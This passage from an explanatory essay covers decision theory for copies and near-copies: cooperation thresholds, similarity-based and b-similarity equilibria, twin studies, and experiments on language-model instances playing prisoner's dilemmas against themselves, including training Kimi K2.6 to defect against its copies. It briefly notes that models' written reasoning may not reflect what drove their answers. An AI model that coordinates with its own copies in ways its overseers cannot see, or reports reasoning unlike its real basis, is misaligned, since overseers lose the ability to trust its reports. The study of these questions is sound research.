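The language model did not change, so strictly speaking the researchers had only given the same function a different input. Yet someone who knew one of these agents before the swap would probably say it had become a different character. Alisch and colleagues suggest that memory may be a second basis of an agent's identity, alongside its initial character. They warn that a safety constraint that holds when an agent is new may fail once it has gathered enough memories. All twenty swaps involved the same authoritarian agent, so memory could contribute a different share in another agent.

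### Copies that stay in touch

Copies can influence how much they diverge. In Overcoming Bias' *Help Me Imagine*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a close-knit community so successful that someone made a hundred exact copies of it, including its people and buildings. Five years later, each copy lives in slightly different circumstances. Hanson asks whether its members would want to ignore the other copies or stay similar to them, perhaps even by watching the same films and eating the same dinners. Staying similar would make the other groups' experience a better guide to their own future, but if they became too similar, they would have nothing left to learn from one another.

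He also points out that news about other copies would change how people behave. If a few copies of a man ran away from home, all the copies of his wife might begin to worry about their own husbands. The news would keep the copies more alike, but an event in one place would now affect all the others.

The same thing happens if the two trust-score copies report to each other after every round and keep one shared score that counts both partners' moves. As before, one partner defects by accident in round one.

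| Round | Both copies | Their partners | Shared score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | one cooperates, one defects by accident | −1 |
| 2 | defect | both cooperate | 1 |
| 3 | cooperate | both defect | −3 |
| 4 | defect | both cooperate | −1 |
| 5 | defect | both defect | −5 |

The copies now act alike in every round, but both are stuck in mutual defection from round 5 on. When they kept separate scores, the accident harmed only one of them.

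## How alike copies must be for the argument to hold

After a year apart, a copy can rarely be sure that its counterpart still has the same procedure, but it may think a match likely. That can be enough for an evidential decision theorist to cooperate, as she did in the earlier example with an agent she thought 90 percent likely to match her.

### The match probability at which cooperation pays

Let r be the probability that the other agent does the same as she does, and suppose that r is the same whichever button she presses. She then expects rR + (1 − r)S from cooperating and rP + (1 − r)T from defecting. Cooperating leaves her better off by R − P if the two match and worse off by T − S if they don't. She should therefore cooperate when r(R − P) is greater than (1 − r)(T − S), which is the same as:

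r > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

With the engineer's payoffs, T − S is 3 and R − P is 1, so the threshold for r is 0.75. If r is 0.8, she expects 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. If r is 0.7, she expects 1.4 from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting.

A long record of agreement is not enough to justify cooperation, because the choices must match "whichever button she presses." Two strangers who each independently defect 95 percent of the time will make the same choice in about 90 percent of their games. But when one of them cooperates, the other has only a 5 percent chance of cooperating too.

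Psychologists call this number the similarity threshold of a game. *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* reports that 73.6 percent of choices were cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 0.61, and 43.5 percent in one with a threshold of 0.83. We would expect this difference if people reasoned evidentially, but it could also arise if they didn't consider similarity at all, because a game with a lower threshold offers more for joint cooperation or less for defecting alone.

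### What happens in the other 20 percent

Suppose the engineer tells an agent that the other player is "80 percent similar" to it. This could mean that r is 0.8. It could also mean that the other player reaches the same conclusion as the agent with probability s = 0.8, whatever that conclusion is, and otherwise defects as standard game theory recommends. On this second reading, cooperating is worth sR + (1 − s)S. Defecting is worth P for certain, because the other player defects either way. The agent should cooperate when:

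s > (P − S) / (R − S)

With the engineer's payoffs, this threshold is only 0.5. The next table shows how much the expected payoffs depend on what the other player does when it doesn't follow the agent. Each cell lists the expected payoff from cooperating, then the one from defecting.

| When not following, the other player | 80 percent similar | 60 percent similar |
|---|---|---|
| does the opposite | 1.6, 1.4 | 1.2, 1.8 |
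| defects | 1.6, 1.0 | 1.2, 1.0 |
| tosses a fair coin | 1.8, 1.2 | 1.6, 1.4 |

At 80 percent, the agent should cooperate in all three cases. At 60 percent, it should defect if the other player would otherwise do the opposite, and cooperate in the other two cases.

The two thresholds are compatible. A player who follows the agent half the time and tosses a fair coin otherwise will match it 75 percent of the time, so s = 0.5 and r = 0.75 can describe the same player. The numbers differ because the scales start in different places. The other player ignores the agent completely when s is 0 but always does the opposite when r is 0, which is as close a connection as a perfect match.

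With the engineer's payoffs, the threshold for s is 0.5 whether the other player cooperates or defects when it isn't following, because defecting gains exactly 1 against either fixed act. The threshold can vary in other prisoner's dilemmas. In the game Hofstadter sent to his friends, it is 1/3 if the other player would otherwise defect and 1/2 if it would otherwise cooperate.

Writers don't always say which reading they mean. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) considers two agents whose decisions are "80% correlated", meaning that if one cooperates, the other does so with probability 0.8. He doesn't say what the other does if the first defects. With his payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1, cooperating is worth 5.8. Defecting is worth 5.2 if the match probability is still 0.8, and 4 if the other player is then sure to defect. Cooperation is therefore better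 on both readings, as he concludes, but it might not be at a lower percentage.

Both thresholds fall as cooperation becomes more valuable. If the "cooperate" button sent 10 dollars instead of 2, R would be 10 and T would be 11. The threshold for s would be 0.1, so a slight resemblance would be enough. The threshold for r would be 0.55. The threshold for r can never fall below 0.5 in a prisoner's dilemma, because T − S is always greater than R − P.

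Causal decision theorists accept neither threshold, since they would defect even if r or s were 1. A functional decision theorist can use the second threshold if she takes s to be the probability that the other player computes the same function as she does, which is a stricter condition than similarity.

### Players who observe how different they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this dispute by asking what the agents' designers should do. Two designers, called principals, each write a policy to play the game for them. Before acting, each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are.

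In the main example, each policy receives a number and cooperates if that number is at most a threshold θ, and otherwise defects. Each principal chooses θ for their own policy. The number is the gap between the two values of θ plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both principals choose 1, the gap is 0, so the number never exceeds 1 and both policies always cooperate.

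Suppose one principal tries to take advantage of this by lowering her θ to 0.9:

1. The gap is now 0.1, so each policy receives 0.1 plus its own random error.
2. Her policy cooperates only if its error is at most 0.8, so it defects 20 percent of the time. Each defection gains her 1, or 0.2 on average.
3. The other policy cooperates only if its error is at most 0.9, so it defects 10 percent of the time. With the engineer's payoffs, each of these defections costs her 2, which is also 0.2 on average.

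A principal gains nothing by lowering θ from 1, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both principals to choose 1. If the "cooperate" button sent 3 dollars instead of 2, she would lose 0.1 by lowering θ.

Causal decision theorists can accept this argument, just as they could submit Howard's MIRROR program. Here the policies need only one rough number instead of each other's full text. But the argument applies to principals, who choose before the policies receive their numbers. If an agent has already received a low number and can still press either button, a causal decision theorist will tell it to defect, because pressing "defect" won't change what the other agent has observed.

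There are other equilibria. If both principals choose a θ of 0 or less, both policies always defect, and neither principal can gain by changing only her own θ. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any result that gives each player at least as much as she could secure against a hostile opponent. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other does so only two thirds of the time. This result is odd for a theory about similar players, and it depends on odd measures, under which a policy can count as more different from its own copy than from some other policy. Oesterheld and colleagues show that without such measures, and under a few further assumptions, the best equilibrium in games like the engineer's gives both players the same payoff.

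### The b-similarity equilibrium

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) instead change the test that defines a Nash equilibrium. Their version is meant to describe how language models reason about similar players, and they don't claim that ideally rational agents would reason this way.

Suppose that n players in a symmetric game all use the same strategy, which we will call "old", and one of them considers switching to "new". She assumes that each of the others will switch with her with probability b and otherwise keep to the old strategy. The players are in a b-similarity equilibrium if no such switch would raise her expected payoff. If u is her payoff, with her own strategy listed first, the condition is that for every possible new strategy:

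u(old, old, ..., old) ≥ u(new, mix, ..., mix), where mix = b × new + (1 − b) × old

When b is 0, nobody follows her and the condition is the ordinary test for a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, everybody follows her, so the old strategy passes only if no other shared strategy would give her more. Because the game is symmetric, the result is then the best the players can get by all using the same strategy.

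In the engineer's game, a player who switches from joint cooperation to defecting expects a payoff of 3(1 − b) + b = 3 − 2b. A player who switches from joint defection to cooperating expects 2b.

| b | Switching to "defect" when both cooperate (staying pays 2) | Switching to "cooperate" when both defect (staying pays 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
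| 1 | 1 | 2 |

When b is below 0.5, joint defection is stable and joint cooperation is not. When b is above 0.5, joint cooperation is the only equilibrium. At exactly 0.5, the players are indifferent, so any shared probability of cooperating is stable. The definition also makes the meaning of "80 percent similar" clear, since a player who doesn't follow goes on as before.

In other games, players may have reason to switch only slightly. With Hofstadter's payoffs and b = 0.6, a player who gives up joint cooperation to defect outright expects 2.6 instead of 3. If she instead uses a private die to defect one time in ten, she expects about 3.014, because a player who follows her rolls a separate die and the two seldom defect together. Full cooperation is stable with these payoffs only if b is at least 2/3.

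Some games have no b-similarity equilibrium at all for certain values of b. Kundu and colleagues give the example of two sellers who each set a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. When b is 0.45, a seller at any shared price above 2 expects to gain 0.1 by undercutting the other by 1. At a shared price of 2, she expects to earn 2.25 instead of 2 by switching to 5. So no shared price is an equilibrium, and letting the sellers randomize doesn't produce one.

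### More players make small differences matter more

Kundu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much players can lose by being slightly different. A player in a b-similarity equilibrium loses at most 1 − b^(n−1) times her payoff range, compared with what she would get if everyone used the best shared strategy. Her payoff range is the gap between her highest and lowest possible payoffs, and b^(n−1) is the probability that all n − 1 other players would switch with her.

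When b is 0.95, this factor is 0.05 for two players but about 0.37 for ten, because the chance that all nine near copies follow her is about 63 percent. For the twenty players in Hofstadter's game, the factor would be about 0.62.

These are worst cases. In the engineer's game the limit at b = 0.95 is 0.15 dollars, but both players cooperate and lose nothing. Ten near copies can also do well in a task that doesn't require all of them to follow. Suppose each has a dollar to keep or put into a common fund, which grows by half and is shared equally among them. A contributor gets back 15 cents for her own dollar and 15 cents for each other player who contributes. She gains on average if she expects at least six others to follow, and at b = 0.95 they almost certainly will. The factor gives a better idea of the danger in tasks that can fail if a single player doesn't follow.

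### The same formula as a moral preference

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull had already used much the same formula to describe moral motives. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) explains that their "homo moralis" gives weight k to the payoff she would get if the other player did as she does, and weight 1 − k to the payoff she actually gets. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends this to many players, where she evaluates her strategy as if each of the others switched to it with probability k.

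In the engineer's game, such a person cooperates when k is above 0.5, just as if she were facing a player who would follow her more than half the time. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that this preference has a similar effect to falsely believing that one's action affects the opponent's. But homo moralis can know that the other player is a stranger who won't follow her, and still cooperate because she values acting as she would want everyone to act. A causal decision theorist could have this preference too. We therefore can't tell from someone's cooperation whether she thinks the other player is like her.

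### Which changes matter

All these formulas need a probability, and to estimate it an agent has to know which differences between copies matter. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that nobody would start defecting against a replica because it had different hair or liked different food. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adds the examples of a near copy who has forgotten a childhood memory and one who is better at basketball. He thinks the correlation stays strong as long as such differences don't affect the agents' reasoning.

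Even a very large change in a copy can therefore leave the argument intact. If one copy spends the year learning Portuguese and the other learns to sail, both may still work through the payoffs in the same way. But if one copy spends an afternoon reading Lewis and comes to agree with him, that changes the reasoning the argument depends on. Oesterheld's general rule is that if someone acts only because of a certain reason, her act gives her no evidence about people who don't know or care about that reason. So a copy who cooperates because she accepts the argument about copies can't take this as a sign that a copy who now rejects it will cooperate too.

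Some changes affect the reasoning but not its result. Trust-score copies with scores of 10 and 7 both cooperate, but copies with scores of 10 and −17 don't both cooperate. A copy who doesn't know what has happened to the other can only estimate the risk. Suppose the other copy has a 5 percent chance each year of changing in a way that makes its choice independent of hers. If she is sure that she hasn't changed, the probability that the other copy still decides the way she does is about 0.51 after 13 years and 0.49 after 14. With the engineer's payoffs, she should stop cooperating in the fourteenth year.

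Learning more about near copies can also weaken a player's reason to cooperate with them. Oesterheld imagines a game played by mail in which each of 20 similar players can either give every other player $2 or take $5 for herself. A player who is about to mail her decision to cooperate meets a postal worker who is almost never wrong about such games. He tells her that 18 of the other 19 will defect. She had treated her own choice as evidence of theirs, but his prediction is much better evidence. Cooperating no longer gives her reason to expect more cooperation from them, so she defects. The others have all heard much the same from him, which is why so many of them defect. If he had told them nothing, they might each have got $38 instead of about $5.

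### Agreements made before the copies separate

The players could have protected themselves by committing in advance to cooperate whatever the postal worker said. Oesterheld describes an agent who has a similar chance. She learns that someone will copy her overnight and make the copies play the same game the next day for a thousand times as much money. Each of the 20 players will get $38,000 if all cooperate and $5,000 if all defect. The agent also receives a book on how to use self-hypnosis to commit to any action.

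A causal decision theorist who cares nothing for her copies should read the book tonight, before she is copied, because whatever she does to herself now will affect every copy. Once the copies exist, she can't affect what the others do, and hypnotizing herself will change only her own behavior. The major decision theories therefore agree that a binding commitment is worth making if nothing else would secure cooperation, but for the causal decision theorist it has to come before the copying.

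An ordinary promise is less secure, because each copy still has to decide whether to keep it. Once the copies have separated, a causal decision theorist who wants money only for herself will break it. An evidential decision theorist will keep it if she thinks the other copy is likely enough to treat the promise as she does. Topper argues that functional decision theorists don't need to bind themselves. When another agent can predict them accurately, they already act as they would have wanted to commit to acting, which he calls "costless commitment".

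Even a simple promise can make near copies more predictable to each other. Without one, each copy has to decide what to do using judgment that may have changed over the year. If both remember agreeing to cooperate, they can follow that agreement, and a difference in their trust scores matters only if it makes one of them reconsider.

Suppose the original agent expects one of its two copies to have a bad year and become distrustful, but can't tell which. It could have them agree to cooperate whatever happens, which would give each copy 2. Or it could allow a distrustful copy to defect, which would give that copy 3 and the other nothing, an average of 1.5. The original should choose the first agreement. But once the distrustful copy knows which one it is, it can get 3 instead of 2 by breaking the agreement, as long as the other copy keeps it.

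This copy is in much the same position as the copy that has seen that its room is blue, and it has at least made a real promise. Its own choice is probably not a sign of what the other copy will do. A copy that has had a good year will keep the agreement without much thought, so a distrustful copy learns little about the other by overcoming its own temptation to defect. Two copies that have both had bad years could learn more about each other from their own choices.

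A copy whose aims have changed has less reason to keep the promise. Oesterheld recommends acting on whatever plan would have seemed best before one received new information, but this doesn't imply that an agent should keep serving aims it no longer has. Suppose one copy now wants only to give money to a hospital. It may still believe that it should keep promises, or that the other copy will keep this promise only if it does too. If it believes neither, it seems to have little reason to cooperate just because an earlier agent with other aims would have wanted it to.

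If the copies foresee such changes, they can make the agreement enforceable. Each could deposit more than a dollar with the engineer and lose it by defecting. Defecting gains exactly a dollar whatever the other copy does, so cooperation would be the better choice even for a causal decision theorist. Strangers could use the same arrangement, because it doesn't depend on the players being alike.

### When a fork is no longer a safe partner

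People who discuss copying online often call a copy that has begun its own life a fork. They disagree about when cooperating with a fork should stop being the default.

Some would count copies as separate agents from the moment of copying. That moment is easy to identify, and each copy can expect the other to choose it as the dividing line. An agent who holds this view can still cooperate with an exact copy because their choices will match, but not out of concern for the copy. One problem is that two copies will then defect over a difference as trivial as their door numbers, like the copies who defected because their rooms were different colors. Both could just as predictably have ignored the numbers and cooperated.

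Others suggest a limit, such as disagreement on at most 10 percent of decisions. But it is hard to say what counts as a decision. Two forks in different rooms will soon make almost entirely different movements, even if they would agree on every serious question. Two forks might also agree on nearly everything except prisoner's dilemmas.

A third group thinks that concern for a fork should fade gradually. This is reasonable because concern comes in degrees, but each agent has to press one button or the other. The expected advantage of cooperating can also shrink gradually, and an agent who follows the thresholds above will switch when that advantage reaches zero, so there is no sudden jump of the kind MacAskill objected to.

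Still others would keep cooperating for a long time if they and their fork had only raised different hands or seen the same room from different angles. They would become suspicious if the fork had read a moving novel or a work of moral philosophy that they had not. This seems the most sensible of the four views, since its holders respond to changes in how the fork decides. But even a change for the better can remove a selfish agent's reason to cooperate. If reading the book has led her fork to cooperate with everyone, its choice no longer depends on hers, and she gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating.

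## How human twins and copies of language models behave

Psychologists have had identical twins play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, and computer scientists have tried similar games with language models, which they can copy exactly. Nobody has put two copies of a person in the engineer's rooms. The results of the twin and model studies need careful reading, because two players can cooperate for reasons unrelated to their similarity, and they can also make the same choice by both defecting.

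### Identical twins

In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each against their own twin. The players were 10 to 82 years old. Identical twins cooperated more often than fraternal twins and were more likely to keep cooperating.

Segal and Hershberger had predicted this from kinship, not from the argument about copies. Evolutionary theory suggests that people will sacrifice more for closer relatives, who share more of their genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, twins also cooperate more than strangers do, but nobody seems to have suggested that they do so because they see themselves as replicas.

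Identical twins also tend to be very fond of each other. *Twins Reared Together and Apart* (Segal, 2017) describes a survey of twins who grew up in different homes and met later. About 80 percent of the identical twins felt closer to their twin than to a best friend, or found the twin more familiar, compared with about 60 percent of the fraternal twins. Identical twins may therefore cooperate out of affection. Repeated play gives them another reason to cooperate, since the other player may punish a defection in the next round.

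Researchers could test for affection in twins as the engineer could with copies, by having them play once and telling some that their twin has already cooperated.

Identical twins don't always get along better, either. In *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, pairs of twins aged 7 to 9 pulled an apparatus to win marbles. The fraternal twins competed more when the children had to take turns being rewarded, but the identical twins competed much more when every success rewarded both children, because they fought over which end of the apparatus to use. The researchers had not expected this and could not trace it to how the parents treated the children. Perhaps the identical twins more often wanted the same end, which would put them in the position of copies that have to act differently.

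### How well do twins match?

Segal reports that the personality scores of identical twins correlate at about 0.5, whether the twins grew up together or apart, and those of fraternal twins at a little over 0.2. A correlation of 0 means that one twin's score doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 means that it predicts the other's exactly.

An evidential decision theorist needs a match probability of 0.75 to cooperate in the engineer's game. If half of all people cooperate, and twins' choices are correlated as strongly as their personalities, then a twin who cooperates has a twin who also cooperates with probability 0.75, so she should be indifferent between the two buttons. Nobody knows whether choices in this game follow personality so closely, but the example suggests that even identical twins may be too different for the argument to give them a clear reason to cooperate.

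*Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* measured matching more directly. Children aged 7 to 13 answered questions both for themselves and while trying to match a partner they could not consult. The 53 pairs of identical twins agreed more often than the 85 pairs of fraternal twins or the 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. This shows that identical twins are better guides to each other's answers, but children who are trying to match have no temptation to defect.

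Some twins may be more alike in how they would respond to a situation than in what they actually think. Segal describes Jack and Oskar, identical twins born in Trinidad in 1933 and separated as babies. Jack grew up Jewish in Trinidad, then under British rule, and became very pro-British. Oskar grew up Catholic in Nazi Germany and became very pro-German. Both did so partly from fear that someone would discover their roots, which were German in Jack's case and Jewish in Oskar's. They disliked each other's politics, but each came to think he would have held the other's views if they had switched places. If they were right, they had similar decision procedures but very different inputs.

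### Same weights, separate draws

Language models come much closer than human twins to being copies. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers its developers set by training it, and on its prompt, the text it receives. Two running instances with the same weights and prompt match more closely than any two people do.

Two instances of the same language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Both instances start with the same probabilities, but the software normally makes a separate random pick for each. An operator could prevent this by having the software always pick the most probable option, or by giving both instances the same random numbers.

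Two instances are therefore like copies that each toss their own coin, except that they keep tossing it as they reason. One different word early on can lead an instance into a different argument. Kundu and colleagues, who proposed the b-similarity equilibrium, told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, that the other player was 80 percent similar to it. In one run the model compared an expected payoff of 1.6 from cooperating with 1.4 from defecting, and cooperated. In another it argued that both players would see that defecting was dominant, and defected.

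Across ten runs with this prompt, the model cooperated 70 percent of the time on average. Two separate instances with the same weights and prompt would therefore make the same choice about 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so one instance's choice would not reliably predict the other's.

### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues gave this test to nine models, with the same payoffs as in the engineer's rooms. They told each model to maximize its own points and gave it a similarity score, which they explained as a measure of how alike the two players were in reasoning about the same strategic problem. The score ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The model answered with a probability for each action, and the researchers collected ten answers at each score.

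In an earlier version of the prompt, the researchers told the model only that it was a certain percentage similar to its opponent. They dropped this wording because the models read it in incompatible ways. Some took it to mean a vague likeness in style or values, while others took it to mean a chance that the two answers would be correlated.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent and then went back to always defecting. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score, and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

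We can also use Kundu and colleagues' cooperation rates to work out what would happen if two instances of the same model played each other after being told they were 100 percent similar.

| Model | What each instance does | Do they match? | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | cooperates | yes | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | defects | yes | 1 |
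| GPT-4o | sometimes cooperates, sometimes defects | only some of the time | between 1 and 2 on average |

All but one of the models would match their own copies, so matching alone doesn't predict cooperation.

The researchers mostly chose cheaper models. Ten answers per score is a small sample, so the exact percentages could easily change with more runs. But the difference between a model that always defects and one that always cooperates is much too large to be due to chance.

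### Do the models calculate?

Kundu and colleagues also changed the payoffs to test whether the models respond as their theory predicts. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no real difference, as expected, because it leaves the threshold for cooperating at 50 percent. When they raised the payoff for joint cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10, with a matching rise for a lone defector, the theory's threshold fell to 20 or 10 percent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once scores reached 10 to 30 percent, but GPT-5.4 mini still defected.

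With the original payoffs, Gemini's behavior came closest to the theory when the researchers let it reason longer. It then switched abruptly at about 50 percent instead of gradually over several scores.

The models usually wrote that a player who did not follow them would defect, which gives the threshold of 50 percent. In a few runs they assumed that such a player would make the opposite choice, which raises the threshold to 75 percent. The sums of 1.6 and 1.4 in the Claude example depend on the second assumption.

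The researchers had another language model check the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Concern for the model's own payoff was common at every score. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of answers. The models rarely mentioned the players' total payoff, so they apparently did not cooperate out of concern for the other player.

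However, *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer. The experiment with different payoffs is stronger evidence because three models' choices changed roughly as the calculation requires, whatever the models wrote.

The reasoning also suggests why Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating at the highest scores. At 100 percent, it wrote that both players reasoned identically and defecting was dominant for both, so both would defect. It used the similarity to predict the other player's choice, but not to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. Binmore would approve of this argument, though oddly the same model used the opposite argument at 80 percent.

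The models did less well in a three-player game. Each player could keep one point or contribute it to a common fund, which grew by half and was split equally. If each of the other two players has a 0.9 probability of contributing when one player does, that player gets back half a point from her own contribution and an average of 0.9 points from theirs, for a gain of 0.4. But DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42 percent of the time, even at the highest scores, and Claude never contributed. Of the models that had cooperated with one other player, only Gemini regularly cooperated with two.

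### Scores that come from dice

A similarity score should matter only if it helps predict how the other player will choose in this game. To test whether the models' choices reflected this, Kundu and colleagues varied the stated source of the score. They attributed some scores to moral dilemmas or questions about decision theory, and others to a survey of interests with questions such as how much one would like to drive a bus.

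The source of the score hardly mattered, although the prompt told the models to think hard about the source's relevance. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score measured how often two series of random coin tosses or die rolls had agreed. The prompt stated that an outside process had produced these results and that they didn't depend on the players' own answers. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally treated such scores as noise, but when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

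Other wording changes had effects that are just as hard to justify. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score had been computed but could not be displayed. When the researchers described the players as "10% different" instead of "90% similar", Gemma stopped cooperating. Under that wording, it cooperated only at "0% different". Claude defected at every score.

People can make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues mention a 2004 experiment in which people were more willing to help a stranger who shared their birthday. But the models' results weaken the case that they understand the argument about copies, because a model can calculate the right threshold and then apply it to a number that has nothing to do with the other player.

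The researchers next measured how similar five of the models really were. Pairs of models often gave the same answers to questions about personality, morality and decision theory, but they agreed far less on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions. When one model judged how similar another was to itself from the other's answers and explanations, it usually found the two very similar, even on the exam where their answers had differed.

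The models then saw these scores and played the prisoner's dilemma, in which joint defection earns 1 point and joint cooperation earns 2. They averaged about 1.7 points when shown the measured agreement on personality or moral questions, and 1.02 when shown the measured agreement on the exam. When shown their own judgments about the exam, which were based on answers and explanations, they averaged 1.62.

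The exaggerated scores led to better results overall, but a high score can hurt a player who cooperates because of it. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are both told they are 90 percent similar. Going by their behavior in the first experiment, DeepSeek will cooperate and get 0, while GPT-5.4 mini will defect and get 3. Even if the two models often give the same answers about morality, they respond differently to a high similarity score in a prisoner's dilemma.

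### Telling a model that it faces itself

Researchers can also tell a model that the other player is the same model, without giving a number. Long and Teplica did this in a repeated game with a common fund. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the total contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the players. They told some players that they were facing "another AI agent" and others that they were facing a model with their own name.

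In the first two experiments, the second message was false. GPT-4o actually played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick played against Alibaba's Qwen3. In the first experiment, the message changed average contributions by as much as 4 points. Except for Llama 4, models that thought they faced themselves tended to contribute less if they were told to put the common good first, and more if they were told to maximize their own payoff.

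The second experiment used different wording, did not ask for reasoning and stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name before every round. (In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 had complained in one game about "the SEVENTH reminder".) The effects were much smaller. For example, when both players had selfish instructions, the message raised GPT-4o's average contribution by only about 0.1 points, compared with about 3 in the first experiment.

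In a third experiment, four instances of one model played together, so the players were copies whatever they were told. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 that it was playing with copies raised its contributions by up to 2.5 points when its instructions favored the common good, but not when they were selfish. The same information raised Qwen3's contributions under selfish instructions and lowered Llama 4's. It had no clear effect on GPT-4o. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

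These results don't suggest that models generally trust themselves. The message also left open whether the other player would make the same choice, and a name alone is weak evidence that it would. The players could learn more from earlier rounds, and the prospect of later rounds gave them other reasons to contribute.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel separated the other player's identity from its expected choice. They analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with another instance of themselves with the same correlation. The models were responding to the expected correlation rather than to the other player's identity, as an evidential decision theorist would recommend.

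Models can also infer how similar another player is to them. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), agents could see how another player had behaved, either toward them or toward the same fixed characters they had played against. Agents that planned well settled consistently on cooperation in simple social dilemmas.

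Meulemans and colleagues explain this with a theory in which an agent is uncertain about its own decision procedure as well as about the other player. The agent predicts its own future actions along with everything else. If it has concluded that the other player behaves as it does, its own inclination to cooperate is evidence that the other player will cooperate too. Scott Buresh also used his own inclinations to predict the other players in Hofstadter's game, but unlike him, these agents change their prediction depending on the option they are considering.

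A record of how two players behaved in similar games is much better evidence than a shared name or a score from dice, though it may show only that they have the same habits.

### Training a model against its own copies

Developers can also change how a model reasons about copies, perhaps without meaning to. In August 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma. A player that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its copy 2. For each version, the model produced 16 separate answers. The researchers scored each answer by the average number of points its action would earn against the other 15. They then trained the model to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

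Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate and 4 defect:

1. A cooperating answer meets 11 other cooperators among 15 opponents. It earns 2 × 11/15 − 1, or about 0.47.
2. A defecting answer meets 12 cooperators. It earns 2 × 12/15, or 1.6.
3. The group's average is 0.75, so the training favors defecting.

The same thing happens whenever a group contains both cooperating and defecting answers, because the defectors always earn more. By the end of training, Kimi had learned to defect. Two copies that both defect get 0 each, when they would have got 1 each by cooperating.

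Kimi's stated opinions also changed after training. When asked which decision theory was correct, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory. On 130 decision theory questions, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal, and only 2 changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi said yes in 0 of 20 tries before training and 18 of 20 afterward.

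The researchers think the opinion changed because answers that reason causally tend to defect, so training that rewards defection also rewards causal reasoning. But the new opinion was not very stable. When they asked whether an online community that favors cooperating was recommending irrational behavior in this game, Kimi still answered no every time.

The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they don't expect developers to train models on this exact game. Ordinary training with several agents might have a weaker effect in the same direction, but nobody knows how large it would be. Other models currently express quite different views. When asked which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol named functional decision theory in all 100 of their answers. That doesn't establish what they would do against a copy, since a model can endorse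 a theory in discussion without following it in a game.

The effect also depends on how the researchers graded the answers. They compared each answer with others in its own group, which measures how well one copy does while the rest stay as they are. If they had compared group averages instead, the group with 12 cooperators would have scored 0.75 and a group with 4 would have scored 0.25, so training would have favored cooperation.
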